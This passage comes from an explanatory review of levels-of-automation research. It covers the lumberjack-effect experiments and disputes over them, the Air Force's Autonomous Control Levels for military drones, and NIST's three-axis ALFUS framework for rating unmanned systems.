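Onnasch and colleagues then looked for a point where the harm begins. They selected six experiments in which the more automated system helped to choose an action, while the less automated one helped only with information. In this group the average tau rose to +0.68 for normal work and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failure when a computer takes over some or all of the choice of action. They advised that if recovery after a breakdown is a serious concern, people should stay at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They also doubted any simple rule that medium automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to raise the risk.

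This is the most useful advice to come out of the experiments, because it refers to a boundary that a designer can recognise. The evidence for it is thin, however. Only two of the six experiments measured performance on the main task after a breakdown, and both came from Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin. The 1999 experiment found harm at a different point, when people stopped implementing actions. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis, and Parasuraman and colleagues had given similar advice about risky decisions, but it is less well established than the figure of −0.90 suggests.

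### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Students served as participants in 14 of the 18 experiments, although real operators have years of training. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). Two of these used military personnel. One group worked on a task outside their expertise, and their performance in normal work fell as automation increased. The other worked on a futuristic scenario that only partly matched their experience. That left one experiment with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots. The degree of automation made no difference to the controllers on any measure. The pilots did better with more automation, but nobody tested them after a complete breakdown.

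Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had spent about twenty years running experiments in realistic simulators and reported that human-factors models had rarely predicted the results. They criticized the meta-analysis mainly for including no warning against applying findings from simple tasks to complex workplaces. The four experiments show that in 2014 nobody had good evidence that the lumberjack effect applied to experts. Four experiments can't establish that experts are immune to it, and an experiment that finds no significant difference may just be too small.

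Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the prediction directly. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire nuclear control room. The experimenters varied the automation of the computer system that supported this work, from a manual condition through three increasing degrees. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. Workload didn't change as predicted, and neither did performance when something failed.

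Wickens and Onnasch, with two colleagues, published a reply. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), made five objections:

1. The wrong thing failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system didn't close, while the computerised procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that suggests a wrong step. Better support could well help a crew to deal with a faulty valve.
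2. The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
3. When the operators rated their own out-of-the-loop problems, the ratings followed the lumberjack prediction, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
4. Eight crews took part in each counterbalanced condition, which may be too few to detect a real difference.
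5. The experiment had no measure of performance in normal work, so nobody could compare normal work with failures.

The objection about the valve is the most serious. The experimenters tested whether automation helps operators handle a plant fault, while Bainbridge's argument was about operators who lose the automation. The objection about situation awareness is also serious, because operators learn which readings matter partly through training. The operators' own ratings are weaker evidence, since people who have heard that automation makes them passive may report that it does.

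The reply weakens the 2020 experiment's case against the effect but adds no evidence that the effect occurs in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues accepted this and said that whether the effect applies to real work is an open question. To settle it, an experimenter would need enough expert crews, a procedure system that fails without warning, a measure of performance before and after the failure, and questions for the crews about the current state of the plant. Licensed crews are scarce and full-scope simulators are expensive, which may explain why most experimenters have used students.

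### The dispute of 2018

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to levels of automation, with a lead article by Kaber, who had run several of the experiments. According to EE World Online's overview, he noted complaints that designers should not use some levels at all, that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes, and that they address the wrong design question. He also acknowledged that individual experiments had produced inconsistent results. Still, he wanted researchers to develop finer-grained levels, because the existing ones were handy and nothing better was available.

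Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly is not very useful, and that a lack of alternatives is no reason to keep it. They doubted that more detailed levels would help, since the concept itself might be flawed. More detailed levels would also need far more data on human performance than anyone was likely to collect.

They gave two examples of practitioners who had stopped using levels. Several airlines had written policies that described cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. After pilots used these policies in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose the right combination for the situation. In oil drilling, a software architect from Schlumberger, an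 oilfield services company, told a 2014 industry workshop that a technical group had reviewed the 1978 and 1999 levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

These cases show that a single ladder suits some equipment badly, the problem that led Parasuraman and colleagues to propose a profile, but they don't show that a profile would fail too. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this answer. If researchers define a separate hierarchy for every stage and every system function, and then let the levels change with circumstances, they end up describing each situation individually. Even if the description is accurate, a designer can't use it to predict how a new system will perform.

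They also listed design questions from highly automated nuclear plants for which they had found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. One was whether a crew should deal with many automated agents, each responsible for a component, or with one agent that represents them all. Another was whether a single operator should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should share the job. In each case, the two designs could have the same level of automation.

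Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich used footstep planning to make a related criticism. A humanoid robot crossing rubble has to place each foot somewhere that will hold its weight. The computer can propose a row of footsteps, and the operator can move one that rests on a loose block. The computer can then check whether the robot can still reach the new position without falling.

On the 1978 scale this might be level 5, because the robot waits for approval. But approving is a small part of what the operator does, and the scale has no level for someone who corrects part of a proposal and returns it. On the 1999 scale the person and the computer generate the options together, an arrangement that performed badly in the experiment. Footstep planning could work better, because moving one bad step is quicker than planning the whole row. A designer could not learn from either rating that the operator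 should be able to see the planned steps on an image of the terrain and move them, or that the computer should recheck the path. Johnson and colleagues proposed working out these requirements directly. For each part of the task, the designer asks who can do it, who could help, and what each party must be able to see, predict and change.

Endsley and Wickens defended levels in the same issue. Their case was that levels organise real findings, because the amount and type of automation have measurable effects on performance, workload and awareness, even if other design choices matter too. Presentation slides hosted by NASA set out the argument in five steps:

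1. Automation helps.
2. Automation can fail.
3. People may then respond badly, partly because they have lost situation awareness.
4. A higher degree of automation makes both the benefits and the problems greater.
5. Designers can reduce the problems through transparency, which means showing people what the automation is doing.

Few of the critics would reject the opening steps, and accident records support them. Of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Valerie Gawron documented in 2019, 58 percent involved people who were out of the loop or lacked situation awareness. But her list can't support the fourth step, because it includes no flights on which the automation worked and no comparison between more and less automated aircraft. The defenders depend on the laboratory experiments for that step, with the weaknesses already described. The fifth step is a separate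 claim about displays. If correct, it limits the usefulness of levels, since two systems at the same level could differ greatly in safety because one has a better display.

The two sides also wanted to use levels for different purposes. Wickens and Endsley treated them as categories that help researchers compare experiments, for which an ordering and a rough trend may be enough. Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether an engineer could use them to choose a design for a safety-critical plant. The engineer would need to know how much recovery time a crew loses by moving from one level to the next, which tau does not measure. Sheridan nearly conceded the point when he wrote that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

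### Whether more automation means less human control

Shneiderman criticised the ten levels for assuming that more automation must mean less human control, which both sides in 2018 had largely taken for granted. A modern camera is a counterexample. It sets its own focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment, and can override the settings. Measuring the light by hand would not necessarily give the photographer more control over the picture.

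The meta-analysis could not have tested Shneiderman's claim that machine autonomy and human control are separate, because Onnasch and colleagues assumed the opposite when they defined the levels as a continuum, with the most machine autonomy at the top and the most human activity at the bottom. Testing the claim would require varying the two separately, for instance by giving two groups the same automation but letting only one of them adjust or override it. The 1999 results give the claim some indirect support, since at levels 3, 5 and 7 the computer carried out every action while the person kept the final choice.

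The objection applies only partly to the four-stage model, because a designer can automate analysis heavily and leave decisions to the person. But the problem remains within each row. The person gets little help at a low level of decision automation and has little say at a high one, so no position on the row describes a system in which the computer works out a complete plan and the person can change any part of it.

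Under Shneiderman's proposal to rate control and automation separately, a high score for human control doesn't show who prevails when the person and the computer disagree, or how quickly the person can intervene. Human control also doesn't remove Bainbridge's problem. A photographer who has always relied on automatic exposure has the authority to switch it off, but may not know which settings to use when it fails.

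## Autonomous Control Levels for military drones

The experiments on levels of automation measured how well people worked with a machine and how they coped when it failed. Around 2000, the US Air Force Research Laboratory was developing software to let drones fly with fewer instructions from the ground, and it had to set targets for that research and track progress towards them. The Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* traces the resulting scale, the Autonomous Control Levels, to a Pentagon research program on fixed-wing aircraft that needed a measure of autonomy in 2000.

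Two years earlier, Chandler and Pachter's *Research Issues in Autonomous Control of Tactical UAVs* (1998) had described the gap that the laboratory hoped to close. Existing methods were good enough for a drone in fairly orderly surroundings, but not for one in combat, where conditions change quickly and much is uncertain. Such a drone has to replan its mission in flight, which they treated as a large optimization problem.

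Sheridan and Verplank's levels do not measure this kind of progress. Suppose a drone proposes a detour around a storm and gives its operator ten seconds to cancel. At first it can avoid only stationary storms. After three years of research it can also handle moving storms, a failing engine and an enemy radar that switches on without warning. It stays at level 6 of the ten because the operator still has ten seconds to cancel. Removing the veto would raise it to level 7 without any further research.

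Bruce Clough, who led the laboratory's work on the problem, explained its solution in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). He wanted a measure that senior managers could understand from a few briefing slides, that covered past, present and future aircraft, and that was detailed enough to show what a research investment had achieved.

### Automatic, autonomous and intelligent

Clough first distinguished automatic systems, which do exactly what they were programmed to do, from autonomous systems, which can make choices without outside influence. An autopilot holds a course that somebody has chosen, while an autonomous guidance system chooses the course and then holds it. A cruise missile is automatic by this definition, because people make all the choices before launch.

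Clough's distinction between automation and autonomy is not entirely sharp, because software that chooses a course is also following its program. It is easier to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, as Antsaklis does, and that suits a graded scale better than Clough's two categories. The confusion Clough complained about has lasted. The Air and Space Power Centre (2025), part of the Royal Australian Air Force, was still urging its readers not to treat "automation" and "autonomy" as synonyms.

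Clough also separated autonomy from intelligence, by which he meant the ability to acquire and use knowledge. The Air Force wanted to know whether a drone would do its job without human help, and a measure of intelligence would not show that. He therefore set aside the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Frost, Goebel and Celaya leave out intelligence tests for the same reason in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*.

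### From survival to the pilot's decisions

The laboratory looked first at existing measures. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had rated simple robots from one to six on three abilities: moving around, acquiring energy and protecting themselves. Clough's team plotted these ratings on a radar chart, with one spoke for each ability, and found that an ant, a toaster and a human all fitted on it. But Frost and colleagues report that the team judged the measure inadequate for drones. That is understandable, since a robot's ability to survive is a poor guide to whether it can find a target or change its plan.

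The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, an engineering research company, had instead started with missions. It divided four missions for combat drones, including close air support and resupply, into five phases from planning to landing. It also listed elements common to every mission, such as communication, monitoring the vehicle's health and working with others. The Air Force team combined parts of both approaches with its own ideas. Its first chart had three axes, but these did not separate some important issues, so the team switched to four.

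Clough's team was writing algorithms to replace a pilot's decisions, so it looked for measures among specialists in human performance. It took its four from the OODA loop, a description of combat by John Boyd, an Air Force colonel. In the loop, a fighter observes the situation, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides what to do, and acts. The results of the action feed the next round of observation, and a fighter who completes the loop faster than an opponent can act before the opponent adjusts. The steps resemble those of the four-stage model, but the team described all four at every level and gave the aircraft one number instead of a profile.

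### Eleven levels under four headings

The Autonomous Control Levels chart runs from 0 to 10. The Pentagon's 2002 roadmap contains a shorter version that starts at 1 and describes each level in only a phrase.

| Level | Air Force Research Laboratory chart | Pentagon roadmap, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | (none) |
| 1 | Execute preplanned mission | Remotely guided |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Real-time health and diagnosis |
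| 3 | Robust response to real-time faults and events | Adapt to failures and flight conditions |
| 4 | Fault- and event-adaptive vehicle | Onboard route replanning |
| 5 | Real-time multi-vehicle coordination | Group coordination |
| 6 | Real-time multi-vehicle cooperation | Group tactical replanning |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Group tactical goals |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Distributed control |
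| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Group strategic goals |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous swarms |

In the full chart, each level also has an entry under observe, orient, decide and act. Three condensed rows show how the entries change.

| | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Allies send the drone data about its surroundings | The drone's own sensors detect others nearby, and it combines this with outside data | The drone infers the intentions of friends and enemies nearby, and depends less on outside data |
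| Orient | People assign a tactical plan and rules of engagement; the drone diagnoses its own faults and compensates for most of them | People assign a plan to the group; drones also predict failures, and the group diagnoses faults and manages resources | People assign the group a strategic goal; the drones infer the enemy's tactics and recognize targets |
| Decide | The drone replans its route when something happens, manages its own resources and stays out of others' way | The drone replans for present and predicted conditions and avoids collisions | The group plans its tactics together; each drone plans its own tasks and can choose targets of opportunity |
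| Act | The drone carries out the plan alone, hundreds of yards from other aircraft | The group carries out the plan, possibly flying 1 to 100 yards apart | The group achieves the goal with minimal supervision, for example by hunting Scud missiles |

At level 4, a drone works out how to reach a destination that people have chosen. For example, if its engine loses power on the way to photograph a bridge and an allied aircraft reports a storm on the route, the drone detects the loss of power and adjusts its controls. It then calculates whether it has enough fuel and height for a longer route, flies around the storm and takes the photographs.

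At level 5, two drones share the job. When one predicts that its engine will fail, the pair reassign the work so that the healthy drone goes to the bridge and the other takes a shorter route. They can fly close together because each detects and avoids the other. The step from level 4 to level 5 therefore adds two separate abilities: predicting engine failure, which is also useful to a drone flying alone, and coordinating with another drone.

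At level 8, people tell a group of drones to stop missile launches from a region without naming specific targets, and the drones have to find the launchers, guess how the crews are hiding them and divide up the attacks. Human instructions become more general as the level rises, from a plan at levels 4 and 5 to a goal at level 8. Clough described full autonomy in much the same way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* (2014) quotes his definition, in which a drone receives goals from people, turns them into tasks without human intervention, and "has authority to make all decisions".

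That last phrase concerns permission, although the rest of the chart grades ability. Otherwise, the upper half of the scale mentions the person only as someone who assigns plans and goals and may give some "supervisory assistance". No level is defined by human approval or veto. This solved the laboratory's problem, because changing the operator's role no longer changed a drone's rating. But designers could not use the rating to judge whether operators would notice a mistake, which was the main concern of Bainbridge and Endsley.

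### Aircraft on the scale and dates for the higher levels

The Pentagon used the levels for forecasting, and the 2002 roadmap plotted aircraft against a timeline from 1955 to 2025. Of the aircraft shown, the Pioneer, Predator and Global Hawk were already flying. All three were reconnaissance drones, although the Predator could also carry missiles. Combat drones for the Air Force and the Navy were still in development, as was UCAR, an armed robotic helicopter.

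The figure rates each aircraft but gives no reasons, so a reader can't check the ratings against the four headings. Such ratings can also diverge widely. Huang's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* reproduces a similar scale from the Army Science Board, which advised the US Army. It puts the Army's Hunter drone at level 2, the Shadow and the Predator at 3, and a cruise missile at 4, for "simple decision making". By Clough's test, the cruise missile is merely automatic because it has no choices to make.

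Several official plans put dates on the higher levels:

- In 2000 the Office of Naval Research was aiming for cooperating, intelligent combat drones by 2020, according to the National Academies' *Review of ONR's Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles Program* (2000).
- The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) led Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* to describe a future of "near-sentient robots" that would handle airlift, long-range strike and air combat within two decades. The plan placed the enabling technologies between 2015 and 2030.
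- The Air Force's flight plan of 2009 had milestones for autonomous flight and automatic attacks on targets between 2015 and 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* describes a longer horizon, to 2047, with drones as wingmen and one pilot directing several aircraft.

Fielded aircraft advanced much more slowly. In 2011 the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* acknowledged that existing systems still involved "a high degree of human interaction". In 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, people operated every US military drone remotely, and the aircraft relied on their own automation only briefly, for instance after losing the radio link. A drone would then fly a fixed pattern, such as a triangle, until its fuel ran low, and return to base. This preprogrammed response fits level 1 or 2 of the laboratory's chart.

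None of the three future aircraft on the 2002 timeline entered service. The Army withdrew from UCAR in 2004, and the Pentagon ended the combined program for the other two in 2006. Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022) urged the Air Force in *Beyond Pixie Dust* to speed up the development of autonomous aircraft that could team with crewed ones. The Air Force's first two prototypes for that role, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, flew in August and October 2025, the year in which the 2002 timeline ended. Mass use of drones in war had not produced the higher levels either. According to *Squads vs Swarms* (2025), from the British defense contractor Roke, the small armed drones in Ukraine had little or no autonomy beyond following waypoints, and needed a controller to fly them or give them detailed instructions. Roke has an interest in that comparison because it sells technology for more autonomous systems.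 Some drones in Ukraine can also steer themselves onto a target in the last seconds. As of late 2026, however, no armed force appeared to field a group of aircraft that fits the description of level 8.

The 2002 roadmap said that progress depended on commercial processors, and extrapolated their speed to a terahertz between 2015 and 2020. Processors still run at a few gigahertz, hundreds of times slower. That can't fully explain why autonomy fell short of the forecasts, since chipmakers kept increasing total computing power by building chips that do more calculations in parallel. The need was also less urgent than planners expected. Over Afghanistan, Reaper drones flew in airspace where nobody seriously threatened them, and satellite links let crews control them throughout. Autonomy is more valuable when enemies jam those links.

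A scale of ability can't determine how much autonomy a drone will be allowed. The 2002 roadmap itself expected commanders to need adjustable levels of autonomy for different rules of engagement. When the Air Force was developing Skyborg, a program for cheap autonomous drones, Defense Daily's *Level of Allowed Autonomy Key Question for U.S. Air Force on Skyborg* reported that a key question was how much autonomy the service would allow them. From the start, reviewers for the National Academies had considered complete intelligent autonomy unrealistic as a goal for all future drones, and they thought human trust would be the hardest thing to achieve.

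### One number for several abilities

Levels 1 to 4 mostly describe how well one aircraft copes with faults and changes of plan. From level 5 upward, every row except the last explicitly describes a group, and from level 7 the names refer to awareness of the battlefield. An aircraft can have one of these three abilities without the others.

Suppose a lone reconnaissance drone can replan its flight path after damage, recognize vehicles, infer where they are heading and decide which to follow. It has some level 8 abilities under "observe", but a strict rater can't place it above level 4, because every entry under "act" from level 5 to 9 requires a group. Two simple drones that hold a tight formation and avoid each other, but can't diagnose their own faults, reach level 5 under "act" and about level 1 under "orient". The pair rank higher than the lone drone if the rating is based on what the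 aircraft accomplish, but lower if it is based on their weakest heading. The roadmap's short version makes this problem worse, because it drops the four headings and reserves the top level for swarms.

Real weapons are also hard to place on the scale. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on radars that it detects, without a person approving each target. Choosing targets of opportunity belongs to level 8, but in most other respects the Harpy carries out a preplanned mission, as at level 1. Averaging the two levels would be meaningless because the scale is ordinal. A single number would also hide the fact that the Harpy selects what to attack, which matters most to anyone worried about the lawful use of force.

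Other engineers tried to fix parts of the chart. The US Army's System Simulation Development Directorate found it useful for fairly large drones on Air Force missions, but less suited to small ones in cities. Its analysts added questions for each level and heading, so that a rater could check specific abilities instead of deciding whether a drone had "battlespace cognizance". *Intelligent autonomy and performance metrics for multiple, coordinated UAVs* proposes measuring collaboration separately, so that a capable aircraft working alone could still score highly on everything else. Clough himself contributed to ALFUS, a later framework that scores the mission, the environment and independence from people on separate axes. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, recommended abandoning autonomy levels altogether.

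Another weakness of the chart is that nobody in 2002 could test its top levels. A test of level 9 would need a group of drones able to infer an enemy's strategy, and an opponent following a strategy. Level 10 calls for awareness of everything in the battlespace, which human commanders don't have either. The order of these two levels is also doubtful, because the "act" entry for level 10 describes an aircraft that needs little guidance, while at level 9 the group already achieves its goal without supervision.

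This may not matter much for a research laboratory, because a research target can be useful before anyone knows how to measure success. Frost and colleagues report that the laboratory was satisfied with the chart as a way to assess drone projects and choose future research. It became a problem when the Pentagon turned the same levels into forecasts, because nobody can check a predicted date for "group strategic goals" until somebody defines what would count as reaching that level. The scale also didn't become the normal way to classify aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the Pentagon's usual categories sort drones by size, weight and altitude, not autonomy.

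### Judging a drone against a human pilot

The laboratory could also have tested whether a system that replaced a pilot's decisions was as good as a pilot. In 2007 aeronautical researchers proposed a version of the Turing test for drones that does this. An autonomous system and a human operator each fly the same aircraft through the same simulated missions, and evaluators compare their average success. Reviewers also rate the intelligence that seems to be guiding the aircraft in each task. Like Clough, the researchers treat the level of autonomy and the intelligence behind it as different quantities, but they measure intelligence, which he had set aside.

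The two parts of the test can disagree. Suppose the software finds a hidden truck in 16 of 20 simulated searches and the human operator finds it in 14. Reviewers might still recognize the software immediately, because it searches in perfectly straight lines and never hesitates. If the purpose is to find trucks, success rates are more useful than the reviewers' impressions, because looking human is no advantage. Comparing success rates also avoids the chart's bias against lone aircraft, because a drone needs no partners to match a pilot.

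Testing a drone against human pilots in simulation has a weakness, which is that the result depends on the simulation. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, staged simulated dogfights in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The program received exact information about the opponent's position, which sensors in a real fight would not provide. A human benchmark is also hard to find for the chart's upper levels, because one person can't fly fifty aircraft at once, and a team of fifty pilots would face the different problem of communicating with each other.

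A test against pilots also wouldn't show a laboratory which ability to develop next, as Clough's chart was meant to. In *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (2014), Durst, Gray and colleagues calculated how well a drone should perform on one mission, tracking a target, and compared the prediction with field tests. They used neither a ladder of levels nor a comparison with pilots. The prediction applies only to that drone and mission, but a field test can prove it wrong, which is not true of a forecast of "battlespace cognizance".

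## ALFUS, the three-axis framework for unmanned systems

When the Air Force Research Laboratory drew up its Autonomous Control Levels, other US agencies were writing their own. The Army Science Board and the Army's Maneuver Support Center each had a set, and NASA was preparing one for a crewed spacecraft. The same robot could be at level 4 for one agency and level 6 for another. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement, tried to end this inconsistency. In its report on the ALFUS group's first workshop, NIST argued that the agencies had to build on each other's work and aim for one approach across government.

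People from more than 20 military and civilian organizations attended that workshop on 18 July 2003. They began developing a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which was to cover robots in the air, on the ground and at sea. Its first client was Future Combat Systems, an Army program with the largest family of robots the Defense Department was then planning. The program's contractors joined the workshops in 2004, and the group later admitted anyone who worked on unmanned systems. By the end of 2007 it had held 17 workshops and produced two volumes, one defining terms and one describing the framework.

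### Autonomy in a context

Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, explain the central idea with a washing machine. It completes a wash without human help, but few people would call it highly autonomous, because the job is simple and conditions inside the drum change little. A scale that measures only human involvement would put it near the top.

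The group therefore set out to rate contextual autonomous capability, which it defined by the missions a system can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and the human independence "that can be allowed" while it does so. The same robot mower might deserve a high rating for cutting a fenced lawn and a low one for cutting a public park where children run in front of it, so a rating means little without a mission and an environment.

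The word "allowed" adds permission to a definition that is otherwise about ability. The difference had already come up at a workshop in October 2004. According to NIST's *ALFUS Workshop #7 Summary* (2004), military users expected people to keep some involvement, about 5 to 10 percent, even at the highest level, while researchers might still aim for none. Participants suggested a range of 0 to 10 percent for the top level, which covers both views, but a reader who sees 10 percent can't tell whether the robot needed the help or its users insisted on giving it.

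The meaning of "level of autonomy" also changed between editions. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, the first volume of the series, Huang (2004) made the level depend on the mission, the environment and human involvement together. In the revised edition, Huang (2008) used the term for human independence alone. Under the later definition, a washing machine can again have a high level of autonomy, although its contextual autonomous capability remains low. Anyone reading an ALFUS level in an old specification has to check which definition it uses.

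### The three axes and their metrics

The framework has three axes, for the mission, the environment and human independence. An evaluator scores each axis on its own set of qualities, called metrics.

| Axis | What raises the score | Examples of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | More subtasks, decisions, collaboration and replanning | Number of layers of subtasks; number of tasks at the same time; share of the mission the robot can do without a prepared plan |
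| Environmental complexity | Fewer workable choices, faster change, poorer visibility | Ratio of possible moves to correct ones; density of obstacles; loss of radio contact |
| Human independence | Less human time, planning and effort | Share of the mission during which an operator intervenes; share of the plan that people prepare; operator workload |

Some metrics are easy to calculate. If an operator intervenes for 12 minutes in a one-hour mission, the intervention ratio is 20 percent. Another metric on the same axis grades the robot's initiative in communicating. At the bottom, people decide what the robot should communicate. Further up, the robot asks the operator to approve a decision, and at the top it finds the right person and negotiates. This metric gives some credit to a machine that stops and asks for help, a behavior that Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels don't include. The group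 also considered adding Sheridan's levels to this axis as a metric.

For the environment, the group proposed a "solution ratio", which divides the number of moves open to the robot by the number that serve its mission. In a flat, empty field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If a robot can set off in twelve directions and only three lead past boulders in its way, the ratio is 4. If no move works, the ratio is infinite.

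The ratio does not capture every difficulty. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, yet the tunnel is much harder to get through. Huang and colleagues therefore added a grade for how restrictive the route is. A bridge 5 percent wider than the vehicle is "highly restrictive", and a bridge narrower than the vehicle is beyond the vehicle's physical capability. The same bridge may be easy for a smaller robot, so the score on this axis depends on the robot as well as the place.

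### From task scores to a mission score

An evaluator works through the mission in four steps:

1. Choose the metrics that apply and give each a weight.
2. Break the mission into tasks and subtasks until each is small enough to score.
3. Score the smallest tasks on the metrics for all three axes.
4. Average the weighted scores for each task, then average the task scores upward until the mission has one score per axis.

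Contractors for Future Combat Systems turned ALFUS into a spreadsheet. In one example, a route reconnaissance includes the subtask of moving to a position at a safe distance. The subtask scores 6 and 8 on two complexity metrics, which have weights of 1 and 1.2, so the spreadsheet calculates a combined score of (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

A proper weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. The tool's formula doesn't do this, so two scores of 10 would produce 11 on a scale that ends at 10. Huang and colleagues hadn't settled whether the weights should add up to a fixed number. In the meantime, they allowed only weights of 0 and 1, which lets an evaluator leave out a metric but not weight the remaining ones differently.

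Even a correct average can hide a serious weakness. A robot with sophisticated tactics and poor perception may get a respectable score although it can't see well enough to use the tactics. In slides for the working group, Huang compared three ways of combining metrics on the mission axis:

- The "serial" method adds the scores and rescales the total to run from 0 to 10. It is simple, but a level 7 may conceal a delay in the robot's responses that makes it useless to the buyer.
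- The "parallel" method takes the lowest score. The buyer knows that every ability reaches at least that level, but developers may have to spend heavily on abilities that hardly matter.
- A tentative "hybrid" method sorts the metrics into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, adds them up within each group, and then takes the lowest of the four results.

The hybrid would at least prevent good planning from making up for bad sensors, but the group didn't make any of the three a rule.

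### The summary levels

Managers who have to justify a budget won't read dozens of metric scores, so the group added a summary model with levels from 0 to 10 and called the full set of metrics the detailed model. A 2007 version describes five points or bands on this scale, which the following table condenses.

| Summary level | Mission | Environment | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Teams of teams, all planning in real time | Least margin for error, greatest change and risk | Almost no interaction |
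| High | Team missions, much real-time planning | Highly dynamic, complex, adversarial | Set strategic goals; interact 6–35% of the time |
| Middle | Tasks for one vehicle, limited replanning | Dynamic but simple | Approve decisions; interact 36–65% of the time |
| Low | Skills of a subsystem | Static and simple | Decide and set waypoints; interact 66–95% of the time |
| 0 | Simplest tasks | Static and simple | Control the robot remotely |

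Each row combines three scores that need not rise together, so the summary fits only robots about equally advanced on all three axes. At the 2004 workshop, someone suggested that a robot shouldn't need to collaborate until level 7. Others answered that collaborating on a simple task may demand less ability than doing a complex task alone, which is a reason not to define any level by collaboration. The Autonomous Control Levels have this flaw, since their upper half describes groups of aircraft. The 2007 summary still places team missions above missions for a single vehicle.

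The participants decided that even a very difficult mission does not make a remotely controlled robot more autonomous, so they set the weights for the mission and the environment to zero under remote control. They let users call this either level 0 or level 1, partly because some users might regard taking the driver out of the vehicle as an achievement that deserved more than a zero.

One participant liked the model because he could use it "as a ruler, as opposed to a number". David Knichel used it that way in his work on collaborative robots for decontamination. He reported that describing the mission, the surroundings and the human role made combat developers think through their requirements without drifting into designing a solution. In his example, a robot at a middle level knows that it must scan an object but not why. At a higher level, it understands that the mission is decontamination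 and plans the scan along with other tasks. Knichel concluded that the model worked for his project, but he asked for clearer guidelines on the metrics.

### Two robots and three rankings

The robots and scores in this example are invented. A scout robot drives ahead of a convoy along a forest track to look for ambushes, and its operator often takes over. A guard robot follows the fence around a depot and rarely needs human help.

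| | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Guard | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Three reasonable ways of combining these scores give three different rankings.

| Method | Scout | Guard | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (7 + 7 + 3) / 3 = 5.7 | (3 + 4 + 9) / 3 = 5.3 | Scout |
| Double weight on human independence | (7 + 7 + 2 × 3) / 4 = 5.0 | (3 + 4 + 2 × 9) / 4 = 6.25 | Guard |
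| Lowest of the three | 3 | 3 | Neither |

An army short of operators might double the weight on human independence, while one that fights in forests might double the weight on the environment. Both choices are reasonable, but a supplier who can choose the weights after seeing the scores can make either robot get the higher score. Even equal weights assume that a step is worth the same on every axis, which ordinal scales don't support.

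Huang and colleagues likewise asked whether designs with the same total score are comparable. A developer could aim for scores of 5, 5 and 5 on the three axes, in the order of the table, or 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6, all of which add up to 15. These designs are not comparable for a buyer whose mission and terrain both rate a 5, because the 2/5/8 design can't do the mission and the 7/2/6 design can't handle the terrain.

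An experimental table in the same volume gives each axis 0 to 3 points and uses the sum as the level, except at the very top. A remotely controlled robot on a hard mission in a hard environment would get 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, although the 2004 workshop had put remote control at the bottom regardless of the mission. The table was only a hypothesis, and the group generally thought that a single number oversimplified autonomy.

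Three separate scores are also more useful than a single total for judging risk. Huang and colleagues suggested that the risk of a mission grows with the gap, on any axis, between the capability it requires and the capability the robot has. If a robot exceeds the mission requirement by three levels but falls three levels short of the environment requirement, its total matches the required total, but it may still get stuck in a ditch.

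### Problems the group could not settle

The 2007 volume openly describes problems with the framework. The mission and environment axes overlapped. In a search for survivors, a pile of rubble is part of the environment, but it is also what the robot has to search, so an evaluator who scores it on both axes counts the difficulty twice. The group considered merging the two axes but kept them separate because this drew attention to things that evaluators ought to consider. It also could not agree on whether a mission becomes less complex when a person does part of it.

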